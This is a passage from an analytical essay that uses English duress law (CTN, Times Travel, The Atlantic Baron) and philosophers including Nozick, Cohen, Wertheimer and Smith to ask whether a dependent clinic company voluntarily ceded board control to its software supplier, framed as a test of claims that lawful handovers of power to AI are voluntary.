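Some writers on AI describe a handover of power as voluntary if nobody breaks the law. If a court upheld the supplier's control of the clinics, they might cite the judgment as proof that the handover was voluntary. Whether the judgment supported them would depend on why the company lost.

A court may reject a duress claim because the threat did not cause the agreement, as in *Huyton v Cremer*, or because the claimant had a real alternative, as Lau did. These findings are good evidence that the claimant had a choice. A court may also find that the victim affirmed the contract after the pressure ended, as the tanker's buyer did in *The Atlantic Baron*. That shows the victim freely chose to keep the bargain, but it does not make the original agreement any freer.

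CTN and Times Travel lost instead because the pressure was legitimate. The judges' concerns about commercial certainty and monopolies may be good reasons for enforcing a contract, but they do not show that a travel agency facing closure within weeks was free to refuse. Beatson, whom Lord Hodge quoted with approval in the UK Supreme Court, defended leaving objectionable conduct unchecked partly because he thought judges should not generally decide what is socially unacceptable. If judges decline to assess whether a threat was decent, their decision to uphold the bargain is not evidence that the threat was decent.

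Someone could defend the inference by defining voluntariness in terms of rights, as Nozick did in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that your choice is still voluntary if the people who limited your options did only what they had a right to do. On this view, if the supplier had a right to leave after 2 months, the company gave up control voluntarily. But the political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this definition implies a justly imprisoned criminal is not forced to stay in his cell. Also, if "voluntary" means only that the supplier stayed within its rights, calling the transfer voluntary adds nothing to calling it lawful and cannot help justify the supplier's rights.

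The supplier has a better argument based on the company's earlier choices. The company freely signed a contract with a 2-month notice period, and could have predicted that the supplier might one day use the notice period. If finding a replacement took only 4 months when it signed, accepting such short notice was sensible.

The company therefore accepted a risk of losing its booking system, and perhaps of having to pay more for it. This is some reason to make it bear a price rise, but a much weaker reason to say that it agreed years earlier to give up control of its board, since nobody had mentioned that price. Similarly, a man who goes hiking without a coat accepts that he may get cold, but he has not agreed to trade his house for a coat.

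### Can a dependent customer agree freely?

A person can still make a voluntary bargain while depending on the other side. Kiener and Patterson quote a 2012 article in which Wertheimer considers a cancer patient who will die without treatment. The patient has no acceptable alternative, but still wants the power to authorise chemotherapy or surgery. A rule that invalidated desperate people's consent would leave them just as desperate and stop them from getting help.

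The clinics would have the same problem. Once a replacement would take 14 months, the company has to accept almost any renewal terms. If dependence made every agreement involuntary, even an ordinary renewal at last year's fee or a contract that improved the service would be involuntary. A supplier that could never rely on such a customer's signature might avoid dealing with it or charge more for the risk.

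One reply is that consent can be binding without being free. The patient has no real choice about the treatment but has good reason to want the consent to count. This reply is consistent, and it separates two questions that people often confuse. But it puts the patient's agreement and the plain demand in the same category, and a useful account of free consent should distinguish them.

Smith offers a way to do this. He would ask whether the person would have accepted the same terms if they could have chosen among several sellers. The clinic company would have renewed at the usual fee even if ten suppliers had competed for its business, so its dependence made no difference to that bargain. It would probably also have accepted a 5 per cent rise if every supplier had raised its prices by 5 per cent. It would never have given a software supplier a majority of its board if it could have gone elsewhere.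 On this test, the company's consent to the plain demand was defective, although an English court would probably uphold the bargain.

Smith admits that a court applying the test may be unable to identify a fair price for something unique, and would then have to ask what this buyer would have accepted without the pressure. The test would also reopen a great many dealings with monopolists if courts applied it without limits. For example, CTN would not have paid for the stolen cigarettes if another distributor had sold the same brands.

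Smith distinguishes an ordinary monopoly, like Gallaher's, from a situational one, where circumstances leave someone with a single supplier, as when a sinking ship has only one rescuer nearby. He thinks courts are better equipped to judge contracts made in situational monopolies. The clinic company's position looks more like the ship's than CTN's, except that the company had years to arrange another supplier.
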